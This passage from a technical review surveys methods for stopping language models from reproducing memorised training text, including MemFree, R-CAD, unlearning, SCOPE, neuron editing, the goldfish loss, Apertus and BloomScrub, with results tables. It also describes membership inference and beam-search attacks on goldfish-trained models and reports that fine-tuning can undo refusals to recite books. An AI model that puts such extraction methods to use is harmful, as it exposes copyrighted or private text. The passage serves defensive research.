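A single long copy can be enough for a lawsuit, and it may not show up in an average. In one example from CoTaEval, the fine-tuned model copied 123 consecutive words from an article about a fatal car crash, but refused to continue the article when given the system prompt. In another, a model with the article in its prompt copied 154 words about an espionage case, and its output was the same with and without the system prompt. Wei and colleagues point to research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If the model does not begin with a refusal, it will probably copy as much as it would have without the system prompt.

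In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the CoTaEval test and recorded the most copying in any single output. They used two news datasets, NewsSpan and NewsQA. The win rates come from a comparison that also included BloomScrub, the rewriting method the paper introduces.

| Collection | Defence | Longest unbroken copy | Most words in copied runs | Win rate |
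|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsSpan | None | 126 words | 157 | 27.2% |
| | System prompt | 126 words | 153 | 33.0% |
| | MemFree | 18 words | 91 | 44.7% |
| | R-CAD | 57 words | 114 | 54.8% |
| NewsQA | None | 64 words | 117 | 26.7% |
| | System prompt | 106 words | 109 | 33.3% |
| | MemFree | 30 words | 88 | 41.5% |
| | R-CAD | 44 words | 90 | 65.3% |

On NewsQA, the longest copy was longer with the system prompt than without it. R-CAD beats MemFree on average but leaves longer unbroken copies. MemFree cut the longest copy on NewsSpan by 86%, but the largest total of copied words fell by only 42%, because MemFree breaks copies into shorter pieces more than it removes them.

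MemFree can introduce errors. In the CoTaEval examples, it turned the 2008 hurricane season into the "200" season and a correct answer of $12,000 into "$12,00". In an article about maternal deaths in Peru, it reduced the longest copied run from 139 words to 4, but semantic similarity fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. None of the eight methods tested prevented high semantic similarity in every case.

### Removing the wording without the facts

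Copyright protects the wording of a news article but generally not the facts in it. The US Supreme Court confirmed this distinction in *Feist v. Rural* in 1991. A good takedown would stop a model from reproducing an article about Steve Jobs's death verbatim, but not from outputting the fact that he died at 56.

Unlearning instead aims to imitate a model that never saw the article. Such a model might not know his age, so unlearning should remove that fact too. Even if this were not the goal, raising the loss on the sentence would make "56" less likely in that context, because L(F) treats every token alike. Removing the fact is appropriate for a leaked phone number, where the fact itself is the problem, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues call complete forgetting "overkill" for many copyright cases.

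In principle, the retain set could protect facts that also appear elsewhere. CoTaEval doesn't test this, because it excludes questions whose answers appear in the retain set. With all four methods, F1 fell at least as far on other articles as on the listed ones, which suggests that unlearning damaged the model's general ability to answer questions.

Later methods that Wei and colleagues did not test may do less damage. One is negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to treat the listed text as a bad answer. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on stories and found no exact copies afterwards. BLEU and ROUGE-L scores fell to the level of a loose paraphrase, but the output was still closer to the stories in style and content than that of a model not trained on them. The study adds that unlearning could remove a legal defence, since European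 law allows some quotations but may not cover disguised ones.

### Memorisation planted for the test

Wei and colleagues used fine-tuning to create the memorisation they tested. They therefore knew exactly which texts the model had seen, but fine-tuning also lowered Llama 2's MMLU score from 48.2 to 35.3 and its MT-Bench score from 6.3 to 4.7 before they applied any defence. The system prompt may also have worked less well as a defence if training on raw news articles made the model less likely to follow instructions.

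The articles were also the last thing the model learned. A developer usually has to remove text that the model learned during its original training, perhaps from hundreds of copies scattered through a huge dataset. Unlearning could be harder in that case, and CoTaEval cannot measure the difference. This problem does not affect the retrieval results, but unlearning and R-CAD do not apply to retrieval.

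A newer benchmark has the same limitation. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 reproduced almost none of five classic novels, so they trained it on the books for 20 passes. It then perfectly copied 36 of 200 test passages, each 200 tokens long. On average, it copied 26.3% of the true continuation word for word.

They tested contrastive decoding, a relative of R-CAD, which subtracts the logits of a smaller Llama model that they had fine-tuned on the same books. The copied share fell to 19–20%, and stronger subtraction did not lower it further. This is probably because the method, to avoid nonsense, rejects any token less than a tenth as likely as the main model's first choice. If the first choice has a probability above 0.91, no other token can pass, so the model writes the memorised word however strong the subtraction is.

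Training the same model to prefer refusals over copies reduced the copied share to 0.2%, but 58% of its answers to simple factual questions became repetitive. For Mistral, another model, 10–14% of answers became repetitive.

Refusals also don't erase the stored text. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), models that refuse to recite copyrighted books can reproduce them word for word after fine-tuning.

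### Suppressing features while the model writes

Other researchers have tried to find where a model represents protected text and intervene there. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) works with the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next. Each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so changing one directly would have unpredictable effects. *SCOPE* therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that translates the hidden state into a much longer list of about 16,000 features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

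SCOPE works as follows:

1. Run the model on protected texts and on general texts, and record the strongest activation of each feature in each text.
2. Score every feature i by Q(i), the probability that it is more active on a random protected text than on a random general one. A score of 0.5 means no preference.
3. Keep the 1,000 features with the highest scores.
4. As the model writes, set any of these features to zero if its activation exceeds a threshold, translate the result back into a hidden state, and continue.

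The method doesn't change the model's weights or search a blocklist during use. The researchers tested it on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), using CoTaEval's texts and three of its measures. The table shows average win rates.

| Model and texts | No defence | MemFree | R-CAD | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, news | 12.9% | 64.5% | 64.1% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 2, books | 6.8% | 49.0% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
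| Llama 3, news | 16.3% | 64.3% | 66.9% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3, books | 8.7% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

SCOPE's lead is smaller on near-verbatim copying. On Llama 3, MemFree did slightly better on MinHash similarity for news and on edit distance for books. SCOPE reduced MMLU scores by less than one point and the F1 score on listed news articles by at most 1.5 points. Suppressing 2,000 features instead of 1,000 raised the win rate on books from 68.5% to 72.5% but lowered MMLU from 63.1 to 57.9. As a check, the researchers doubled the activations instead of suppressing them. The win rate fell from 8.7% to 4.1%, which means the outputs came closer to the originals.

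However, the results are win rates, so they don't show whether the model still copied any long passages. The researchers used publicly released models, which may never have memorised these texts. It is also doubtful that the features represent copyright as such. The general texts were exam questions, and many of the selected features respond to elements such as dialogue and plot transitions, which are just as common in novels that anyone may copy. Zhang, Hu and Wan reply that the model could still summarise other books and answer questions about other news. But neither task requires the model to write a story, so these tests could miss a general loss of narrative ability.

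### Editing the weights

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, change the weights themselves, without further training. Their method starts from a passage that the model is known to reproduce after a certain prefix. It edits individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. Each neuron has an activation a, which varies with the input, and a fixed output vector v, and it adds a × v to the hidden state. Switching the neuron off would remove everything it contributes, including to unrelated text. The researchers instead alter v so that it no longer favours the memorised word:

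1. Choose a word in the memorised continuation, other than punctuation or a common word such as "the".
2. Find up to five layers that push most strongly towards that word, and up to five neurons in each.
3. Calculate a change to each neuron's output vector that reverses its push towards the word and disturbs the scores of all other words as little as possible.
4. Recalculate on the edited model and repeat at another position, until the budget of 5 or 20 vector changes runs out.

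Only a fraction c of the requested change takes effect, and c depends on the word. With the chosen settings, an edit multiplies a neuron's push towards the word by 1 − 21c, so it reverses the push only if c is above about 0.048. In an early version that edited a single position, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable. The full method therefore edits the positions where the predicted suppression is largest relative to the size of the change.

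The main test used 634 passages of 20 tokens that OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, reproduced with a BLEU score of at least 0.75. It reproduced 336 of them exactly. After each edit, the researchers generated 21 outputs by greedy decoding, random sampling and beam search (which tracks several candidate texts at once). They counted the passage as recoverable if any output reached 0.75 again, so the test also covers near-verbatim copies. REVS, an earlier editing method, needed about 376 vector changes per passage.

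| Model | Recoverable after 5 changes | After 20 changes | After REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 24.5% | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| OLMo-1B | 90.2% | 84.4% | 36.1% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.7% | 65.3% | 14.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The new method beats REVS only on the model used to develop it. However, a single REVS request on Llama 2 lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions by almost nine percentage points on average.

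Counting only exact copies would have made the edits look far more successful. On Llama 2, REVS left no exact copies, but 14% of the passages were still recoverable nearly verbatim. On OLMo-7B, a version of the new method that edited only the most promising position left 5.2% of passages recoverable exactly and 50% approximately. Testing with greedy decoding alone would have reversed the ranking in the table, since it recovered 12.6% of passages after REVS and 14.5% after five changes with the new method.

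The edits can also affect how the model predicts the same words in other sentences. Hakimi and colleagues collected other sentences in which OLMo-7B had correctly predicted one of the edited words. The model got 19% of these predictions wrong after five changes and 53% after 20, compared with 4% for REVS. Scores on general benchmarks fell by only about half a percentage point at most.

Damage builds up when a developer handles many requests. The researchers applied edits for 100 passages in a row and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. With five changes per passage, perplexity rose from 16.6 to 17.9 after 50 passages and to 69.5 after 100, averaged over three orderings of the requests. The final figure ranged from 18 to 124 depending on the order. A hundred passages of 20 tokens is about the length of five 400-token news articles, and CoTaEval's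 blocklist has 1,000 articles.

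## Leaving tokens out of the training loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed changing the original training, whereas unlearning and weight edits act on passages a model has already memorised. Their goldfish loss leaves out certain tokens, so the model reads the whole text but never learns to predict those tokens. When it later starts to recite a passage, it has to guess them, and a wrong guess makes its output diverge from the original.

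### The masked loss

Ordinary training measures how well the model predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), with the sum running over all N tokens

The goldfish loss adds a mask G, a list with a 1 for every token that counts and a 0 for every token that doesn't:

Goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

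Here |G| is the number of tokens that count towards the loss. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The ordinary loss is 0.75. If the mask leaves out the token with a probability of 0.25, the goldfish loss is the average over the other three, 0.54. It would be the same if the masked token had a probability of one in a million, so training does nothing to make that token more likely in that context.

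The masked token stays in the text as context for later predictions. The mask leaves about one token in k out of the loss, where k is a number the developer chooses. Hans and colleagues mostly used k = 4.

### Choosing the tokens

The simplest mask leaves every kth token out of the loss, counting from the start of the training sequence. This works if a passage always starts at the same position in the sequence. But on the web, the same news story appears under different headlines and after different advertisements, so the mask leaves out different tokens each time, and the model eventually learns them all.

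Dropping tokens at random has the same weakness. With k = 4, each token has a one-in-four chance of being left out each time the passage appears. After ten repetitions, the chance that a given token was left out every time is about one in a million. Random dropping therefore reduces how often the model trains on each token, but the model still eventually trains on nearly every token in a repeated passage. In tests by Hans and colleagues, random masks allowed more memorisation than the alternatives, though the difference was smaller than this reasoning suggests.

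Their preferred method computes the mask from the text itself. A hash function turns the h tokens before xᵢ into a number between 0 and 1, and the mask leaves xᵢ out of the loss if that number is below 1/k. The same h tokens always give the same number, so a repeated passage has the same gaps every time, except possibly among its first h tokens, whose hashes depend partly on the text before the passage.

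A small h can prevent the model from learning common phrases. With h = 7, for example, the mask might always leave out "Power" after "the Los Angeles Department of Water and". With a larger h, the hash also depends on the words before the phrase, so the mask leaves out "Power" in some sentences and keeps it in others. But a larger h also makes the mask more fragile, because changing one token changes the hash at each of the next h positions. Hans and colleagues chose 13, reasoning that there is rarely a good reason for a model to memorise a particular run of 14 tokens. They also recommend standardising details such as unusual spaces and dashes before hashing.

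### Why exact copying becomes unlikely

A calculation by Hans and colleagues shows how small gaps add up. If a model gives every token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999, random sampling reproduces 256 tokens exactly with probability

0.999²⁵⁶ = 77.4%

Now suppose that the mask left out a third of the tokens and that the model gives these a probability of 0.95, based on its general knowledge of language. The probability falls to

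0.999^(2 × 256/3) × 0.95^(256/3) = 1.06%

The result depends heavily on the length of the passage. For 16 tokens, the same figures give 98.4% under ordinary training and 75.3% with the goldfish loss.

However, the same figures imply very few errors. About 85 of the 256 tokens have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the other 171 have a 0.1% chance. If the model returned to the passage after each error, the average output would contain 4.4 wrong tokens. If those errors were spread out, the output's BLEU score, counted in tokens, would be about 0.96, far above the 0.75 at which Ippolito and colleagues call a text memorised. The model could therefore match the passage exactly in only one run out of a hundred and still copy it almost perfectly in nearly every run.

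Whether this would happen depends on whether the model returns to the passage after an error and on how easy the missing tokens are to guess. The calculation doesn't establish either. Many outputs under MemFree did return to the passage, but those models had trained on every token. A 0.95 probability of guessing correctly is plausible for the end of a stock phrase but far too high for a surname. At 0.5, the average output would contain about 43 errors, even if the model recovered from each one.

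The goldfish loss is mainly a defence against copying long passages, because the mask may not leave out any of the tokens in a short secret. If a phone number is four tokens long and k = 4, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that the mask leaves out none of its tokens. With k = 50, a setting that later models use, the chance is 92%.

### Tests on repeated Wikipedia articles

Hans and colleagues first tried to make a model memorise as much as possible. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for 100 further passes over 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model reproduced 84 of the articles exactly after ordinary training, and none after training with the goldfish loss at k = 4.

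The goldfish model's output was still closer to the articles than chance would explain. By ROUGE-L, the subsequences it shared with the originals were about twice as long as those of a model that had never seen them. The gap was much larger on BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meaning of two texts. The goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 5% for the unexposed model and 97% after ordinary training. Hans and colleagues conclude that the model might still leak paraphrases. This may be a good outcome for copyright, but a paraphrase could still reveal a private fact.

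Their other main experiment was closer to normal training. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of web text mixed with 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. They also trained a control model on the web text alone. With k = 3 or k = 4, the distribution of ROUGE-L scores largely overlapped with the control model's. This is the paper's best evidence that the method prevents near-verbatim copying, because a model that made an occasional error and then returned to the passage would have scored close to 1.

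The researchers also recorded where each output first differed from the original. If the mask had no effect, about 1/k of these first differences would fall on a masked token.

| k | Expected by chance | Mask on every kth token | Hashed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 94.1% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 92.5% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 13% | 61.7% | 74.3% |
| 32 | 3% | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 51.1% | 40.8% |

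As intended, the model usually departs from the training text at a masked token, one that was left out of the training loss. Even at k = 128, masked tokens account for about 50 times as many departures as chance would produce. The remaining departures occur at tokens the model did train on.

### The cost in training text

A model learns less from a text if some of its tokens are left out of the loss. Hans and colleagues found that the goldfish model lagged slightly behind an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text, but caught up once it had trained on the same number of unmasked tokens. With k = 4, it needed 26.7 billion tokens of training text to match an ordinary model trained on 20 billion. On standard benchmarks, they found no systematic difference between the goldfish models and the ordinary one.

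A developer can reduce the extra training text needed by masking tokens only in risky sources, masking only late in training, or masking fewer tokens. At k = 50, the model needs only about 2% more text, but the masked tokens are much further apart.

### Attacks on goldfish models

The goldfish loss does little to hide whether a text was in the training data. Hans and colleagues tested two membership inference attacks on 2,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 2,000 others. One attack uses only the model's loss on a passage, which tends to be low for text the model has seen. The other also uses how far a standard compression program can shrink the passage, to allow for text that is easy to predict anyway. The table shows how many training passages each attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others.

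| Training | Loss only | Loss and compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Goldfish, k = 8 | 54.6% | 95.8% |
| Goldfish, k = 4 | 8.5% | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, k = 3 | 3.5% | 69.5% |

The better attack identifies most of the passages despite the defence, because the model still trained on two thirds or three quarters of the tokens in each one. The defence looks strong only against the simpler attack.

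An attacker can also try to fill the gaps with beam search, which tests different guesses for a missing token and continues with those that make the rest of the passage most likely. With 30 candidates, this recovered little from the model with k = 3, but more as k increased. The attacker needs the opening of the passage and control over decoding, so the attack is realistic mainly against models whose weights are public.

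Unlike differential privacy, the goldfish loss offers no mathematical guarantee. Its practical advantage is that repeating a text in the training data doesn't weaken it, provided the mask is the same for every copy.

### Models with 70 and 405 billion parameters

Larger models memorise from fewer repetitions, so a test at 1 or 7 billion parameters is weak evidence about the largest models. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) tested the goldfish loss on Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. Nine of the paper's authors had also worked on the goldfish loss, so the test was not independent.

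In one experiment, researchers trained each model further on groups of 200 Wikipedia pages, with one, four or six passes over each group, and kept another 200 pages as a control. They then prompted the model with the start of each page and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models with up to 13 billion parameters did so for fewer than 1% of the pages on average, even after six passes. After six passes, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did so for 47% of pages and that of Llama 3.1 for 67%. Models of that size reproduced about 5% of pages after a single pass, so some copying would have occurred even with perfect deduplication.

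With the goldfish loss, exact copying fell to about the level of the control pages for both the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, though it still rose slightly with training in the larger model. The researchers think the larger model had probably already learned the masked tokens during its original training. It could reproduce over 10% of the control pages before the experiment began. Adding the goldfish loss late doesn't remove text a model has already learned.

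These results are weaker evidence than the size of the models suggests. The researchers set k to 2, which leaves out half of all tokens and would double the amount of text needed for full training. They also ran the largest model only once. Above all, they counted only exact copies, so the results don't show how much near-verbatim copying remained.

### Longer passages and a lighter mask

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) measured near-verbatim copying with a much lighter mask in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, 2% of them from public-domain books. The books included groups of 500 passages that each appeared between 1 and 128 times. For the goldfish versions, they chose k = 50 and h = 50 after testing settings on a smaller dataset made up entirely of books.

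The test gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on ROUGE-L for most passages it had been trained on 128 times. The goldfish models scored below 0.4 in every case.

Unrelated passages score about 0.18 in this test, so 0.4 is more than twice the chance level. An output that copied the first 134 tokens exactly and then continued with unrelated text would score 0.4. Such a run is possible because at k = 50 the mask leaves out no tokens in 36% of 50-token passages and in 7% of 134-token passages. The researchers caution that goldfish models still tend to memorise more as they get larger or are trained on a passage more often. The light mask stops a model from reproducing pages of a book, but a maximum score of 0.4 does not rule out a copied paragraph.

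Leaving tokens out did little harm to the models' ability. The goldfish version of the 8-billion-parameter model predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the ordinary version, with a perplexity of 12.4 against 13.2, and scored higher on most benchmarks. The 1-billion-parameter goldfish model predicted text slightly worse than its ordinary version. These small differences may be variation between training runs.

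### Where the prompt begins

A model trains on text in blocks of fixed length, here 8,192 tokens. The main finding of Xu and colleagues is that test results depend on the offset, which is the number of tokens between the start of the block and the start of the prompt. Ordinary models recited far more at offset 0 than when the prompt began even 64 or 128 tokens later. The researchers attribute this to the opening tokens of a block, which seem to act as a cue for the rest.

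The effect of prompt length depends on the offset. At offset 0, the smaller models recited most with only 50-token prompts, and longer prompts reduced recall. The 8-billion-parameter model recited well at any prompt length. At other offsets, longer prompts helped but never fully made up for the missing cue from the start of the block. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts revealed more memorised text in GPT-Neo. The two results are compatible if most of the GPT-Neo test passages did not begin at the start of a training block.

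With a good prompt (50 tokens at offset 0), the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of the 500 passages that appeared 128 times in its training data.

A test at the wrong offset can make any defence look effective. Xu and colleagues report that the original goldfish tests used prompts of 1,998 tokens, which left at most 50 tokens of each 2,048-token article to reproduce. An article therefore counted as memorised if the model could finish it. The comparison between 84 memorised articles and none is still fair because both models received the same prompts, but shorter prompts might have revealed more memorisation in either model. Xu and colleagues' own goldfish tests are more demanding in this respect because they used short prompts at offset 0. However, they used only greedy decoding, so they do not show what a beam search would recover.

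Repetition can also distort the scores. When ordinary models could not continue a passage from memory, they often repeated the same text over and over. Repetitive text shares few words with any book, so it gets a low ROUGE-L score even if the model would have copied more under another decoding method.

### Apertus

Apertus, a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), is the largest known use of the goldfish loss in full training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The developers also removed personal information and the content of websites that opted out of AI crawling from the training data.

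The Apertus developers used the same settings, k = 50 and h = 50, citing a calibration in Xu's 2025 master's thesis, *Quantifying Training Data Retention in Large Language Models*. The four people who wrote *Positional Fragility* also worked on Apertus. One sentence in the Apertus report says the mask is randomly sampled for each batch, which would defeat its purpose, but the rest of the report makes clear that the mask depends on a hash of the preceding 50 tokens.

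To test memorisation, the developers added passages from public-domain books to the training data up to 128 times each. They then gave the model prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens and compared 500 tokens of its output with the original. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model with 500-token prompts. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. The longest copied run is an average, converted here from a share of the 500 tokens.

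| Times seen in training | ROUGE-L, greedy decoding | ROUGE-L, nucleus sampling | Longest copied run, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 5 tokens |
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 5.5 tokens |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 5 tokens |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 6.5 tokens |

A passage that the model had been trained on 128 times was hardly more likely to reappear in its output than one it had never been trained on. The random samples matter because greedy decoding often produced loops, and its output had less than 60% of the variety of words in the original texts. The sampled text was almost as varied as the originals and no closer to them. The measure of copied runs fills a gap in the earlier study by showing that the average output did not contain a copied paragraph.

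It is harder to say how much of this is due to the mask, because there is no 70-billion-parameter Apertus trained with the ordinary loss for comparison. The smaller ordinary models in Xu and colleagues' study memorised text they had seen 64 or 128 times, and the researchers extrapolate that an unprotected 70-billion-parameter model might memorise text after only two or three exposures. But those smaller models were trained on 83 billion tokens, while the repetitions in Apertus were spread over trillions of tokens, which gave the model far more time to forget a passage between copies.

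It is similarly unclear how much the goldfish loss hindered Apertus's training. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the developers' complete recipe needed 30–40% less text than a standard one to reach the same training loss. The recipe combined the goldfish loss with several changes meant to make training more efficient, so the trial can't isolate the effect of leaving out tokens.

### Famous texts and broken masks

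Only 22 of the 10,672 test passages had a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear many times in ordinary web data.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues trace the failures to small differences between copies. Their book passages have a line break about every 21.5 tokens, while copies on the web break lines elsewhere. An extra space also changes how some copies are split into tokens. A difference of one token changes the hash, so the mask leaves out different tokens in each copy, and the model can learn from one copy the tokens left out of another.

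The hash's long context makes this worse. With h = 50, every hashed stretch of text contains at least two line breaks, so two copies with different line breaks hardly ever share a mask. The chance that independent masks both leave out the same token is 1 in 2,500, or one token in every five passages of 500 tokens. With h = 13, the hashed text would sometimes fit between line breaks, and the masks would agree in those places. Removing line breaks before hashing, in line with the earlier advice to standardise the text, would have solved this problem. It wouldn't help with changed words, which are common in web data, as Shilov and colleagues found for fuzzy duplicates.

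The failures are also some indirect evidence that the mask works elsewhere, since they show that Apertus could memorise long passages when the mask did not work. But these texts are so famous that the model probably saw them far more than 128 times.

When prompts began at later offsets in a passage, Apertus's recall of the most-memorised 5% of passages fluctuated within a narrow range instead of dropping sharply, as it does in ordinary models. Different passages also became recoverable at different offsets. The developers suggest that each starting point exposes a different stretch without masked tokens. An audit of a goldfish model should therefore try several offsets, because a passage that can't be recovered from its opening may be recoverable from the middle.

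CSCS (2026) announced a new version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, it continues training the original models, the smaller on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion. The 2025 measurements do not cover anything memorised during this further training.

### Moving a passage away from the start

Because of the sensitivity to position, Xu and colleagues also tried a defence that changes where a passage appears in the training block and leaves the loss unchanged. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each block with excerpts from randomly chosen books, so that the passage they wanted to protect always came after unrelated text. They then prompted the model with 500 tokens from the protected part and measured the ROUGE-L score of the next 500.

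| Times seen | 1B, ordinary position | 1B, moved | 8B, ordinary position | 8B, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.178 | 0.185 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.191 | 0.179 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.182 | 0.888 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.181 | 0.965 | 0.181 |

Moving the passage reduced copying to the level of unrelated text, even after 128 exposures. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the longest unbroken copy fell from 95% of the 500 tokens to about 1%. Longer prompts and different offsets did not make the model reproduce the passages, and scores on general benchmarks did not drop noticeably.

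The perplexity figures are less reassuring. For the moved passages, the larger model's perplexity fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.28 for each true token. That is too low to recite 500 tokens, but the model clearly learned a good deal about the passages, and greedy decoding is a weak test of how much. The developer also has to know in advance which passages need protection and find every copy of them, whereas the goldfish loss applies to all text without such a list.

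Smaller training batches also helped, though much less. With the total amount of text held constant, ROUGE-L on frequently repeated passages was up to 0.15 lower with the smallest batches than with the largest. The smallest batches also improved the model's predictions, but they slowed training.

### Other changes to training

Giving tokens different weights in the loss is less drastic than masking them. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) bases the weights on TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. After ordinary fine-tuning of all 1.1 billion parameters of TinyLlama, the spans of its output that matched the training text averaged 8.3 tokens, and the longest filled the entire 128-token output. The weighted loss cut the average by 57.8% (95% confidence interval 34.9% to 71.1%),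 to about 3.5 tokens. The reduction averaged only 14% for five models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, but these models had memorised much less to begin with. The evidence concerns exact copying after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the method would work in a full training run.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) instead gives the model a place to store repeated text. The method reserves some neurons and activates a fixed selection of them for each document. Repeated wording tends to collect in those neurons, while general patterns found in many documents collect in the shared ones. The developer can then switch off the reserved neurons after training. In experiments on simple children's stories, models of several sizes then had a high loss on repeated passages, where an ordinary model's loss was close to zero.

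Like the goldfish loss, the method depends on recognising repeated passages, because every copy of a passage must activate the same neurons. When the researchers gave half of the repetitions the wrong identifier, the method isolated memorised text less well. Altered copies on the web would probably have a similar effect. A high loss on a passage is also only indirect evidence that the model would not produce a near-verbatim copy.

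*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) instead discourages memorisation by adding a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the model gives an n-gram a much higher probability than it did before fine-tuning. This requires running the original model alongside the new one, so fine-tuning takes more compute.

*ParaPO* (2025) collects passages that a model has memorised from its original training data, pairs each with a paraphrase, and trains the model to prefer the paraphrase. The method significantly reduced verbatim copying in models of up to 8 billion parameters, the largest tested. It does not target copying of characters, events or style in new wording, and a model that has learned to paraphrase a private record may still reveal the record's contents.

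## Rewriting copied passages and staying close to a safe model

MemFree replaces single tokens, so most of a copied passage can survive around the replacements. BloomScrub, a later method, finds copied passages in the finished answer and has a model rewrite them. Near access-freeness, a definition from 2023, limits how far a model's output probabilities may differ from those of a safe model that never trained on the protected work.

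### The BloomScrub loop

Zhang and colleagues designed BloomScrub to prevent long quotations in particular. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete answer.
2. A Bloom filter finds the passages in the answer that also occur in the protected texts.
3. If the longest of these quotes is shorter than a limit τ, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise, a rewriting model receives the answer and a list of the quotes, with an instruction to reword them.
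5. The program returns to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.
6. If a long quote remains after the last round, the system can refuse to answer.

The filter stores every run of 25 characters in the protected texts, ignoring differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation. When consecutive overlapping runs match, the program merges them into one quote, so 26 matches in a row make a quote of 50 characters. The overlapping runs can come from different documents, so the program also catches some quotes stitched together from several sources. A Bloom filter never misses a stored item, so the program finds every quote of 25 characters or more. It can also produce false matches, which can cause unnecessary rewrites or refusals.

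BloomScrub needs only the finished text, so it also works with models whose logits are secret. But the user has to wait for the whole answer and any rewrites. The developer also has to keep BloomScrub's filter secret, as with a complete MemFree filter, because its entries overlap.

### Long quotes before and after rewriting

Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure that counts quotes from anywhere in the protected texts, not only from the expected continuation:

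%R > Q(τ) = share of responses that contain any quote longer than τ characters

BloomScrub was tested on Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on either 28,000 New York Times articles (NewsSpan) or 10,000 CNN articles (NewsQA). The prompts were the first 200 tokens of each article, and the original Llama model rewrote the copied passages. Without a defence, around 20% of responses contained a quote longer than 100 characters. With BloomScrub, the share was 0.0% on NewsSpan and 0.1% on NewsQA, though 10.9% of NewsSpan responses and 5.6% of NewsQA responses still contained a quote longer than 50 characters.

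The next table compares responses with the true continuation and gives the worst case in each dataset.

| Defence | Longest shared string, NewsSpan | Longest shared string, NewsQA | Most words in copied runs, NewsSpan | Most words in copied runs, NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters | 157 | 117 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 114 | 90 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 91 | 88 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 63 | 84 |
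| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 | 63 | 84 |

BloomScrub's advantage is clearest in the length of the longest single copied passage. On NewsQA, its largest total of copied words is only four below MemFree's, and its average win rate is lower than R-CAD's (52.7% against 65.3%).

Removing the list of quotes from the rewriting prompt raised the share of NewsQA responses with a quote longer than 50 characters from 5.6% to 12.1%.

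BloomScrub hardly changed accuracy on questions about the articles, but this test seldom triggers a rewrite because short answers rarely contain a long quote. A more informative test used a language model to rate how much of the original's information the continuations kept. On NewsQA, the average rating was 2.5 out of 5 with BloomScrub and 2.8 without a defence.

### What the certificate covers

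Zhang and colleagues call the method "certified" because no response can contain a quote of τ characters or more from the stored texts when refusals are switched on. In their test with τ = 50, the measured rate was zero.

The certificate covers only exact quotes, ignoring differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation. A copy with one wrong letter in every 50 characters would pass without a rewrite because its longest exact run is 49 characters, yet its edit similarity to the original would be 98%. A phone number is too short for the filter to detect. The table also shows that refusals left the largest totals of copied words unchanged, so a response could satisfy the certificate and still share 84 words with a 200-token passage, in several shorter runs.

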